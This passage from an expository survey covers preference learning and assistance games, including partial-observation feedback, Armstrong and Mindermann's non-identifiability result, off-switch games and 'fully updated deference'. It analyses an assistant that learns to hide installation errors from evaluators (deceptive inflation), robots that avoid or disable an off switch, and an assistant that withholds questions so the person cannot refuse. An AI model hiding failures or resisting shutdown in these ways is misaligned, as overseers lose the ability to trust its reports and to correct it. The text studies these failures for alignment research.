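The certainty-equivalent learner therefore hides errors and loses 0.5 reward per installation. More comparisons from the same evaluators only make its estimate of 4.5 more precise. It would choose normal logging only if the evaluators were more than 83 percent sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

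The evaluators' beliefs are wrong for this assistant because they don't know its policy. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if evaluators knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it. If they learned that the trained assistant always hides its errors, they would treat every silent log as a failure, and new comparisons would favour normal logging. A developer who keeps collecting comparisons could benefit from this only by telling the evaluators what the assistant does.

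### Hiding failures and proving innocence

Lang and colleagues name two ways a policy trained on such feedback can go wrong, and define both relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best one.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the reference policy, it makes evaluators overestimate its results more on average and looks better to them. In the example, hiding errors raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

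Overjustification occurs when a policy makes evaluators underestimate it less but earns a lower true reward. Suppose CUDA installations succeed only 10 percent of the time, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver. Evaluators who are 90 percent sure that a silent log conceals a failure value stopping at −4.4, although its true value is 1. The learner instead tries CUDA with normal logging, which averages −2.5. Evaluators can then see that the assistant hid nothing, but the average true reward is 3.5 lower than if it had stopped. More suspicious evaluators would have prevented the hidden errors in the earlier case, but here their suspicion leads to overjustification.

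The paper proves that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best to the evaluators looks strictly better than the optimal policy but is actually worse. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, because skipping the separate reward model doesn't change what the evaluators see.

These examples are deliberately small and use simulated evaluators. For evidence from language models, Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which training with evaluators who had a partial view or little time led to deceptive behaviour.

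### What remains when the learner knows the evaluators' beliefs

A learner could avoid the basic mistake by modelling what evaluators believe after seeing each log. Suppose it knows these beliefs exactly. Let G be the true total reward of each attempt, and let B be the table of beliefs, which turns these totals into the evaluators' valuation of each log. Lang and colleagues prove that another set of totals G̃ fits unlimited comparisons exactly when

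G̃ = G + G' + c, with G' in ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here c is a constant. The kernel, ker B, contains every change to the totals that averages to zero under the evaluators' beliefs for every log. Γ adds up the rewards of the states in an attempt, so im Γ contains the totals that some reward function could produce. The remaining ambiguity therefore consists of changes to the totals that a reward function could produce but that don't affect how the evaluators value any log.

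Such a change exists in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Suppose evaluators who see that log consider both cases equally likely. The true total is 11 in each case, but totals of 13 with error hiding and 9 with normal logging have the same average, so they fit the comparisons equally well. Under those totals, hiding errors is worth 4 and normal logging 2.5, so the ambiguity changes the best action. A mean-reward policy whose prior treats shifts in either direction as equally likely would log errors normally, but this result depends on the prior.

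Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner in four settings, using the exact choice probabilities of simulated evaluators. The standard learner chose a suboptimal policy every time. The learner that modelled beliefs chose the best policy in three settings. In the fourth, the CUDA example with the numbers in the table above, it chose a policy that still hid errors. More data could not have helped, since it already had the exact probabilities. Ambiguity also remained in one of the settings where it succeeded, and they attributed that success to luck.

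In their other example, about installing a Python package, knowing the beliefs removes the ambiguity. A silent log could mean that the assistant stopped or that it succeeded quietly. But the learner can work out the value of stopping from attempts with unambiguous logs, and then calculate the value of success from the average. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals. If ambiguity remains, modelling beliefs may not improve the results. In another of their examples, some of the rewards that fit lead to worse policies than ignoring the problem would.

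In the CUDA example, the learner needs different data. If evaluators could see the commands behind two successful installations, one of which hides errors, they would split evenly under the true totals. If the rival totals of 13 and 9 were correct, 98 percent would prefer the installation that hides errors. An adaptive learner should request a full view of these installations, because its behavior depends on which totals are correct. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive evaluations based on full views with many cheap ones based on partial views. They also suggest letting people question the assistant about what it did, though getting reliable answers is an unsolved problem.

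### Differences that people overlook

People can also miss something that is in plain view. In the model from *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, attention scales the reward difference and each pair has its own default leaning, so any reward can fit the choices. Proposition 3 of the paper gives the defaults that make a candidate reward v fit. If ℓ_ij is the observed log-odds of choosing option i over option j, and β_ij is any attention level that isn't negative, they are

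η_ij = ℓ_ij − β_ij × (v_i − v_j).

For the tea drinker, ℓ is 1. Suppose we claim that coffee is better by 3 and that attention is 0.5. The formula then gives a default of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 towards tea, so a strong habit of drinking tea would hide a preference for coffee.

If we assume there are no defaults, the choices show which option in each pair is better. The size of the difference remains unknown, as it does when the amount of noise in the choices is unknown. The learner can still pick the better of two options that people have compared, but it needs that size to evaluate a gamble.

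An even split in people's preferences between two answers is hard to interpret. The answers may be about equally good, or one may contain a serious mistake that few people notice. A Bradley-Terry learner gives them about the same reward in either case.

Uneven attention can make that learner choose the wrong answer even when the majority is right about every pair. In the paper's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In one version, people choose A over B 60 percent of the time, A over C 60 percent, and B over C 88 percent, because they notice C's faults mainly when they compare it with B. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit assigns rewards of about 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C. The certainty-equivalent policy therefore chooses B, even with unlimited data.

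Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C should add up to those of A over C. Here they add up to 2.4, but the observed value is 0.4, which reveals the problem. This check can't detect every bias. If people are biased towards concise answers by an amount that depends only on each answer's length, the log-odds still add up, and the learner wrongly includes this bias in the reward.

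### What votes and response times reveal

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* applies this check to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The analysis excludes ties and rarely compared pairs, leaving 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can represent was 4.2 percent of the total, measured by weighted squares. When votes were simulated from a set of scores, this share averaged 2.5 percent by chance and reached 4.2 percent in fewer than 1 percent of simulations.

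The votes therefore don't fit any single score per model, though the misfit is small. Uneven attention could cause this, but so could combining votes from different people asking different questions, even if everyone pays full attention. Counting ties as half a win for each model weakened the evidence for a misfit, raising the p-value to 0.06.

The paper's other data set has known right answers. In an earlier experiment by Tavares and colleagues, 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of the same difference in closeness on their choices varied sixfold between participants. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but almost none about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close, and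 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

One extra second spent looking at a bar was also associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, similar to the effect of one full step in actual quality. This resembles a default leaning, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

Annotation systems can often record response times, which might help a learner distinguish close calls from large differences that people barely notice. But the experiment tested perception rather than preference, and it doesn't show that response times would reveal a difference people miss entirely. Someone who doesn't notice an invented fact might take just as long as someone comparing two equally good answers.

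### Why choosing better questions isn't enough

Even if the learner knows the attention level and there is no default, low attention makes comparisons much less informative. Suppose the true gap is either 1 or −1, and the learner wants to identify the better option with at most a 5 percent chance of error. By the paper's bound, the learner needs at least 4 comparisons if the attention level is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1.

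The paper proves a similar limit for a learner that chooses each question based on previous answers. Such a learner can pick the most revealing pairs, but it will still learn slowly if people give every pair little attention. The paper therefore recommends changing how people evaluate, for example with tools or debates that draw their attention to relevant differences. It also recommends treating even splits with suspicion when safety is at stake.

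An adaptive learner could use such help as an experiment. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and a fact-checking tool raises the share choosing the more cautious answer to 73 percent. If the tool increased attention and left the default unchanged, the cautious answer must be better, because only the reward term could have moved the log-odds in its favour. This inference requires both different data and an added assumption about the tool's effect, since a tool that simply made people favour cautious answers would produce the same shift.

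### When the way people reason is unknown

Defaults and attention follow a formula, but people may also reason in unknown ways. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what a learner can infer if it knows nothing about how a person turns preferences into actions. They call this link a planner, which takes a reward function R and produces a policy. A planner p and a reward R explain the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π.

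Suppose someone sets an alarm for 7 every night, switches it off when it rings, and sleeps until 9. At least five explanations fit.

| Reward | How the person chooses | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up at 7 is good | Plans well at night but gives in to sleepiness | Get the person up |
| Getting up at 7 is bad | Reverses this reward, then chooses as in the row above | Let the person sleep |
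| 1 for each action the person in fact takes, 0 for others | Takes the best immediate action | Set the alarm, then switch it off |
| −1 for each action the person in fact takes, 0 for others | Takes the worst immediate action | Never set the alarm |
| 0 for everything | Follows a fixed routine, whatever the reward | Anything |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like those in the last three rows degenerate. These pairs fit any behaviour perfectly because their reward or their planner copies it. Any reward can fit the behaviour, since some planner maps that reward to exactly what the person does.

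Watching a person in more environments isn't enough to identify their reward if the learner doesn't know how they choose actions. When the robot's controls were reversed, one more demonstration from a sensible expert could help show whether the expert valued the goal or the button. But someone who wants to keep the robot away from the goal, and always picks the worst action for doing so, would press the same buttons as a sensible expert who wants the robot to reach it, with either set of controls. The learner could identify the reward from the demonstrations only because it already had a correct model of how the expert chose.

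This ambiguity is harmless in a system that only has to predict or imitate the person, because any pair that fits will do. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the same paper, compares this to physics, where the relative probability of two theories with identical predictions doesn't matter in practice. But the ambiguity does matter for an assistant that acts on the inferred reward, because the rows of the table call for opposite actions.

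The possible loss is large. For any reward R, a policy's regret under R and its regret under −R, the reward with every value's sign reversed, always add up to the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can achieve under R. So every policy has a regret of at least half that gap under at least one of the two rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. The fair coin's loss of 0.5 at the junction with reversed controls was also half of the largest possible loss.

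### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. They show that favoring simplicity doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs.

The shortest program that specifies a planner and reward fitting the behaviour can be used to generate that behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn this into a degenerate pair, for example one whose planner returns the same behaviour whatever the reward. Such degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so a sensible explanation and its opposite have similar lengths.

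These results depend on what counts as "slightly longer". Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a 10-bit difference means odds of about 1,000 to 1. The proof therefore doesn't show that a simplicity prior gives a sensible reward and its opposite equal weight. But it gives no reason to expect the sensible one to be shorter, since code that finds the worst action is as short as code that finds the best. The lengths also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest code, but only if they already knew the right answer.

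Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are much more complex than degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. Psychologists have found, for instance, that irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about what counts as rational. These arguments are plausible but don't prove the conjecture, and as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, a precise definition of a sensible explanation would probably already solve the problem.

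### Assumptions that turn behaviour into evidence

People face the same ambiguity when they infer what others want, yet they do it routinely and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They hope that a small set of these assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from enough data.

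With the alarm, we might assume that people's plans reflect what they want better than their half-asleep actions do, which favours getting the person up. We might equally assume that their choices count most at the moment they have to get up, which favours letting them sleep. We can't learn which assumption is right by observing more mornings of the same behaviour, and a learner with the wrong one may become very confident in a bad decision.

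If a learner asks a person what they want, the answer is also behaviour that the planner has to explain. Suppose the learner starts with even odds on whether the person wants to get up, and the person says they do. If it assumes that such statements are right 80 percent of the time, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour. If it thinks the person's statements are equally likely to be right 80 percent of the time or 20 percent of the time, the odds stay even. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

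Several kinds of data therefore help only if the learner assumes something about how at least one of them relates to the reward. It can then use that one to study the others. For example, if it assumes that what people say after a good night's sleep is reliable, it can compare those statements with what people do at 7 and estimate how strongly sleepiness affects their behaviour. An adaptive learner would ask its questions when it has most reason to trust the answers.

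Some researchers have tried assuming that people are close to noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such method promising. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent, which relies on the true planner being near the starting point.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

Some assumptions require much less than full rationality. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study people who make yes-or-no decisions without being sure of the facts. In their running example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one costs c, and failing to treat someone who is costs 1 − c. (Any set of costs reduces to this form as long as right decisions cost less than wrong ones.)

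If the probability of a heart attack is q, treatment has an expected loss of (1 − q) × c, and doing nothing has an expected loss of q × (1 − c). The doctor should treat whenever q is at least c. If she treats patients at 12 percent but not at 8 percent, c lies between 0.08 and 0.12. A value of 0.1 would mean she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

With a perfect test, every such doctor would treat exactly the patients who need treatment, whatever her value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of these decisions could reveal c. Similarly, choices between certain outcomes couldn't show how much a risky win was worth. Uncertainty helps because it makes each decision a gamble, with odds that differ between patients.

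They also calculate how many decisions are enough. To estimate c to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, the learner needs

log(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common patients with probabilities near c are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the learner needs 369 decisions to get within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. If patients near c are a tenth as common, it needs ten times as many.

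An adaptive learner that could choose the patients would need far fewer. By always picking a probability in the middle of the remaining range, it would get within 0.01 after six decisions. In practice it would have to describe hypothetical patients, and Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may judge a described case differently from one they experience. It could instead search existing records for patients whose probabilities are near its current estimate, and so learn from real decisions while focusing on the informative ones.

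The same idea could reduce the ambiguity about the CUDA logs. Evaluators who thought error hiding and normal logging equally likely after a success gave a valuation of 11 under both the true totals and the rival totals of 13 and 9. If extra information lowered the probability of error hiding to 20 percent, their valuation would still be 11 under the true totals, but 9.8 under the rival ones. A learner that knows how the extra information changes evaluators' beliefs could tell the true totals from the rival ones without showing evaluators the commands.

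### A doctor who ignores part of the evidence

Laidlaw and Russell also consider doctors who make the best decision they can from only some of the information. Suppose a heart trace puts a patient's risk at 90 percent, but the doctor looks only at blood pressure and pulse, which suggest 8 percent. If she doesn't treat the patient, a learner that assumes she used everything infers that c is above 0.9, as if she considered unnecessary treatment far worse than a missed heart attack. A learner that is told what she looked at infers only that c is above 0.08. It can estimate c from about as many decisions as it would need for an ideal doctor.

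If the information she uses is unknown, the learner has to infer it too. This is still possible under a further condition: roughly, any different set of measurements that could almost reproduce her decisions must also almost reproduce those she would make with a slightly different c. The number of decisions in the guarantee then grows with 1/ε² for small ε, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. Without the condition, c may be impossible to identify.

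None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because the learner assumes a lot about the planner. A doctor who preferred wrong decisions but always chose the worst rule for making them would treat the same patients as a doctor who preferred right decisions and chose the best rule. Laidlaw and Russell rule out the first doctor by assumption. They also assume that the learner knows the true probabilities and that the doctor minimises her expected loss, though real people often weigh risks differently.

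The result also depends on the kind of imperfection. If the learner knows only that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal, it can't identify c exactly even with unlimited data. Suppose she treats everyone whose risk is at least 12 percent, and the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If her true c is 0.10 or 0.14, she loses only 0.0002 per patient on average by using this threshold, so a learner that allows for errors of that size can't rule out any value of c in that range. An assistant that copied her threshold would lose equally little with the same mix of patients. In a clinic where almost every patient's risk is close to 12 percent, the same uncertainty about c could lead to a loss of up to about 0.02 per patient, a hundred times as much.

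## An assistant that can ask, wait or be switched off

The doctor would have treated her patients the same way if nobody had been trying to infer her values. A person working alongside an assistant has more to consider, because the assistant responds to her actions while she can still correct it. The standard model of this situation is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

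### One reward that only the person knows

In the game that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the person acts first at each step, and the assistant observes that action before acting. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the two actions, and θ is the person's goal. Only the person knows θ. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each of the person's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected return.

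If the person's policy is fixed, the assistant faces a planning problem in which the goal is hidden. Its probabilities summarise everything it has learned about the goal, so it can plan as if they were part of the state. The value of an action then includes its effect on later probabilities, so the best policy is adaptive. The designer doesn't have to add a bonus for curiosity, because asking, waiting and working all count towards the same return. As with adaptive policies in general, computing an exact solution is usually too slow for practical use.

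### Starting work before asking

Suppose an assistant has to paint a room. The owner wants blue with probability 0.6 and green with probability 0.4, and she is out for the first hour. Priming the walls takes an hour and painting them takes another. The right colour is worth 10, the wrong colour is worth 0, and each hour beyond the second subtracts 1.

| Plan | First hour | Then | Expected value |
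|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | Prime | Paint blue | 6 |
| Learn, then act | Wait for the owner | Ask, prime, paint | 9 |
| Adaptive | Prime | Ask, paint | 10 |

The adaptive assistant starts with the work that both candidate goals require, and asks which goal is right once its next step depends on the answer. An assistant that must finish learning before it acts can't do this. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that an assistant in an assistance game can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning does, according to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026).

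The assistant can use the same calculation to decide which questions to skip. Suppose the only paint in the house is blue, and the owner would value a blue room at least as much as an unpainted one even if she prefers green. Then her answer about which color she prefers can't change what the assistant should do. Asking would waste her time, even though the assistant would learn more about her reward.

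Uncertainty also gives the assistant a reason to keep its options open. Suppose a blue-tinted primer would raise the value of a blue room to 10.5 but lower that of a green one to 7. The tinted primer is worth 9.1 on average, less than the 10 from white primer, even though blue is more likely. It is the better choice only if the probability of blue is above about 86 percent.

### What one block can reveal

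The owner could name a colour. In many tasks, though, the assistant has to infer the goal from the person's own work, and what it can infer depends on why she chose each action. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) cites a result from the 2016 work that only watching someone do a task optimally is generally not the best way to learn how to help.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrate the problem with a person and a robot who build a shape from four blocks. Two are already stacked, and each player adds one more. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one on top and one at the side, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

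Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2, and the person puts her block at the side. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the expert acts as if alone. An expert acting alone would always choose the side for the wide shape, and would choose it half the time for the tall one. The probability of the wide shape therefore rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes it.

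Putting her block on top wouldn't help her either, because the robot would then put its own at the side and complete the same shape. If she wants the wide shape, she can't get it. This happens whenever the starting probability is below one third, however reliably she chooses.

The robot would do better to take into account that she knows it is watching. If she wants the tall shape, a block on top leaves a literal-minded robot in no doubt, while a block at the side leaves some room for error. When the robot's choices contain Bradley-Terry noise, she can expect a reward of 1.76 from the top and 1.32 from the side. She should therefore choose the top for the tall shape, and a robot that expects this can treat a block at the side as a signal for the wide one. Both shapes then earn the full reward of 2. (The noise matters, because a literal-minded robot that never made mistakes would complete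 the tall shape after either move, so she would have no reason to prefer the top.)

Researchers call a person who chooses actions partly to inform the robot "pedagogic", and a robot that expects this "pragmatic". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies under two conditions. Every goal must have actions that are best for that goal and no other once the person considers the robot's response, and using those actions as signals must not reduce the reward. Checking these conditions and computing the policies take time proportional to the number of goals times the number of action pairs.

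The proof also assumes that the person's choices contain almost no errors. If her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape only from 20 to 31 percent, and the robot still builds the tall one. If she is five times as sensitive to differences in reward, the same block raises the probability to 71 percent.

A pragmatic robot can also do harm if the person isn't trying to signal anything. Suppose she acts as if alone, and wants the wide shape one time in five. The literal robot then earns 1.6 on average, while the pragmatic one earns 1.2 because it misreads half of the people who want the tall shape. With pedagogic people, the literal robot still earns 1.6 but the pragmatic one earns 2, so the pragmatic robot is better only if more than half of people are pedagogic. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this kind of concern by noting that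 a pragmatic robot gives the person more control over the result. That is true here, but people who don't know they have this control may use it by accident.

### Showing one's intent

*Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations* (Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2024) describes games in which one agent knows its own goal and plans how to teach it. The others estimate that goal from the agent's movements and respond to their current estimates. The agents may have different objectives, so these games are more general than assistance games.

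The informed agent minimises a weighted sum of its task cost and the error in the others' estimates. In the simplest version, an uncertain agent predicts the informed agent's next action from its estimate of the goal, then corrects the estimate in proportion to the prediction error. If the goal is a single number that affects the action with strength K, and the correction has step size α, each step multiplies the error in the estimate by 1 − αK². When αK² is 0.5, ten steps reduce the error to about a thousandth of its original size. If K is zero, the goal doesn't affect the action and the estimate never improves. Li and colleagues' proof of fast learning therefore requires every part of the goal to influence the informed agent's actions.

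They compared this planner with a passive one that acts as though the others already knew its goal. In one experiment, two robot arms had to lift a pot by opposite handles, and only the left arm knew which handle it would take. With the new planner, the left arm exaggerated its movement towards that handle, and the right arm's estimate converged faster. In another experiment, a simulated pilot changed the intended landing spot halfway through a descent. The autopilot's estimate followed the change faster than with the passive planner, although the new planner hadn't anticipated the change.

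A third experiment shows when teaching isn't worth the effort. A simulated person and a robot carry a table that starts at an angle of about 35 degrees, and the robot initially expects the person to want about 6 degrees. Li and colleagues gave no weight to the error in the robot's belief, so the person would correct it only to make the task easier. When the person wanted 63 degrees, correcting the robot was worthwhile. When the person wanted 17 degrees, closer to the starting angle, the error did little harm and the person left it in place. The robot's belief then converged more slowly than under passive play, but the task cost was lower.

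Teaching of this kind doesn't always make the others better informed. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the informed agent achieves a lower cost than it would if everyone knew its goal from the start, because it can steer their actions through their beliefs. This can't happen in an assistance game, because no pair of policies can earn more of the shared reward than a fully informed team. The informed agent also has to know the others' initial estimates and how they learn, which a person working with an unfamiliar assistant may not know.

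### Learning a code together

A person and an assistant who interact many times could develop their own signals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game in which the person's preference may change every round. She sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant sees her action and responds. Both then observe the reward, which gives the assistant evidence it lacks in many of the earlier cases, such as the robot with reversed controls.

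With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion possible conventions, each pairing a policy for the person with one for the assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by treating a convention as a list of responses, one for each action the person might take. The person then takes the action whose response best suits her preference. Adding another response helps less when the list already has good ones, and these diminishing returns make an approximate search fast.

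They provide a learning algorithm for each player. The person's algorithm rarely changes its policy, and the assistant's adapts quickly when it does. Over T rounds, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the reward from the best fixed convention, minus a learning loss that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes, the loss falls to roughly √T, which is about 32 times smaller over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every such game unless RP = NP, a conjecture about computation that is widely doubted.

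A 63 percent guarantee is weak enough to meet without learning from mistakes. The shop that stayed at a price of 3 never corrected its estimate, yet it earned 84 percent of the best revenue. The theorem also covers only a person who follows the prescribed algorithm and whose preferences don't react to earlier rounds. It shows that two cooperative programs can learn to coordinate without excessive losses, but it doesn't establish how well an assistant would do with people who signal in their own way.

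Signals are less trustworthy when the assistant serves several people. Suppose Anna wants a room at 20 degrees and Ben wants 24, and the assistant sets the average of their requests. If Anna is honest, Ben can get 24 by asking for 28. Fickinger and colleagues use a theorem from voting theory to show that this problem is hard to avoid. When demonstrations matter little compared with what the assistant does later, any deterministic method that gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do must either limit the outcome to two options or let one person decide. People have less incentive to exaggerate when they have to experience what they demonstrate. Ben might ask for a lower temperature if he had to sit in a room at 28 degrees to request 28.

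### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, reduces the assistance game to a single decision. A robot is considering an action. It can act without letting the person stop it, it can switch itself off, or it can defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +3 or −2 with equal probability, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the person knows which value is true, she allows the action when it is worth +3 and stops it when it is worth −2, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. The robot leaves the switch alone because the information in her decision raises the expected value from 0.5 to 1.5.

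More generally, let u be the unknown value of the action. Deferring to an informed person who makes no mistakes is worth the average of max(u, 0), which is never less than the larger of 0 and the average of u. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove the same result for a robot that learns the person's preferences from comparisons.

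If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh her errors against its own uncertainty. The last column of the table shows how often she must be right, whichever value is true, for deferring to be at least as good as acting.

| Probability of +3 | Acting | Deferring to someone always right | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 93.1% |
| 99% | 2.95 | 2.97 | 99.3% |
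| 100% | 3 | 3 | 100% |

A robot that is certain of +3 therefore never gains by deferring, and it loses by deferring to anyone who makes mistakes. A certainty-equivalent robot behaves the same way, even when it ought to be uncertain. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that used a single best-fitting estimate never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, and three ways of approximating that uncertainty led to similar decisions.

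*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. So the robot defers only if it is uncertain enough and the person is accurate enough.

Whether the robot asks also depends on the penalty it assigns to interrupting. When the probability of +3 is 90 percent, even a perfect answer is worth only 0.2 more than acting at once, so a robot that counts an interruption as a loss of 0.3 will act without asking. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their role as supervisors should not penalise the robot for sending them messages.

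### When the assistant sees something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows as much about the situation as the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may then avoid being switched off even if the person it is helping is perfectly rational.

A travel booking can show why. Only one ticket is left, and the assistant can see whether it is for a train or a plane. Only the traveller knows whether she will bring her child. All four combinations are equally likely, and not travelling is worth 0.

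| Ticket | With her child | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 3 | −1 |
| Plane | −2 | 4 |

Suppose the assistant can only ask "Book it?" without naming the ticket. If it always asks, she should always say yes, because saying yes averages 0.5 with her child and 1.5 alone, or 1 overall. The assistant does better if it books trains without asking and asks only about planes. She then knows that any question is about a plane, so she declines when her child is with her, and the average rises to 1.5. But when she is alone, she gets a train ticket she would have refused.

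If the assistant could name the ticket each time, it would always ask and the average would be 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that more information or communication never lowers the best expected payoff. Designers may keep the assistant under supervision more effectively by improving what it can tell people than by forcing it to ask uninformative questions.

### When there is nothing left to learn

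The case for deferring depends on the assistant learning something from the person's decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ryan Carey (2018) object that once an assistant has learned everything it can, it acts on the average of the remaining possible rewards rather than deferring, even if different actions are best under different rewards. This objection is known as "fully updated deference".

Suppose the assistant has used all the available evidence and still considers +3 and −2 equally likely. If no further behaviour could distinguish them, the assistant must expect the person to behave the same way under both, including in how she uses the switch. Let c be the probability that she lets the action go ahead. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5, while deferring has an expected value of 0.5 × c. If there is any chance that she will press the switch, the assistant therefore expects to do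 better by disabling it.

This could happen because the person doesn't know which value is true, or because the assistant has the wrong model of her, since how people turn their wishes into choices may be unknown. If she does know and would press the switch whenever the value is −2, the assistant is giving up 1.5 for 0.5. It won't discover the mistake by watching her press the switch, because its model treats a press as equally likely whichever value is true.

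### Certainty about what to do

One reply to the objection is that an assistant doesn't need to be certain about the reward if it is certain about the policy. Fickinger and colleagues describe a case where this works, in a setting that Chan and colleagues studied in 2019. In each round, a person suggests one of several options and a robot chooses one. If she suggests the best option more often than any other, a robot that follows her most common suggestion has finite expected regret, without ever learning how much any option is worth.

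Whether the reply works after full updating depends on which candidates remain. The table compares the same assistant in three cases, with its loss measured against the best choice under each candidate.

| Remaining values, equally likely | Average | Choice | Loss if the first is true | Loss if the second is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and +1 | 2 | Act | 0 | 0 |
| +3 and −2 | 0.5 | Act | 0 | 2 |
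| +3 and −4 | −0.5 | Switch off | 3 | 0 |

In the first case, the ambiguity is harmless and the reply is right. An informed person would allow the action either way, so disabling the switch wouldn't change what she gets.

In the second case, the assistant is certain that acting has the highest average value, but it isn't certain that the person wants it to act. The reply succeeds only if these two kinds of certainty are the same. The third case differs from the second only in how bad the bad outcome is, which error-free choices can't reveal. The assistant would be just as certain about its policy in the third case, although that policy is the opposite.

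Still, the objection doesn't show that acting is a mistake in the second case. If the probabilities are right and no one can provide better information, acting is the best option on average, and a person who pressed the switch at random would make things worse. The danger is that the probabilities are wrong in a way the person can detect but the assistant can't.

An assistant that allowed for this could still have a reason to obey. Suppose that after a press it gives some probability to a disaster that its model left out, in which the action is worth −50, and otherwise values the action at 0.5, as before. It should then switch off if the probability of the disaster is above about 1 percent. This allowance makes the press informative again, but the designer has to build it in, and it has to remain in place whatever the assistant learns later. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*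 (2025) leaves open the related question of whether designers could use what they know about human preferences to choose priors that favour deferring.

### Leaving some options unranked

Most methods of learning from comparisons assume that a person can always rank two options. Benavoli and colleagues propose dropping this assumption. Preferences are incomplete if a person considers some pairs incomparable, for instance because each option is better in a different respect.

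Suppose someone cares about both a short commute and quiet. She lives in a quiet flat in the country, and her assistant finds a flat in the city.

| Flat | Commute | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3 | 1 |
| Country | 1 | 2 |

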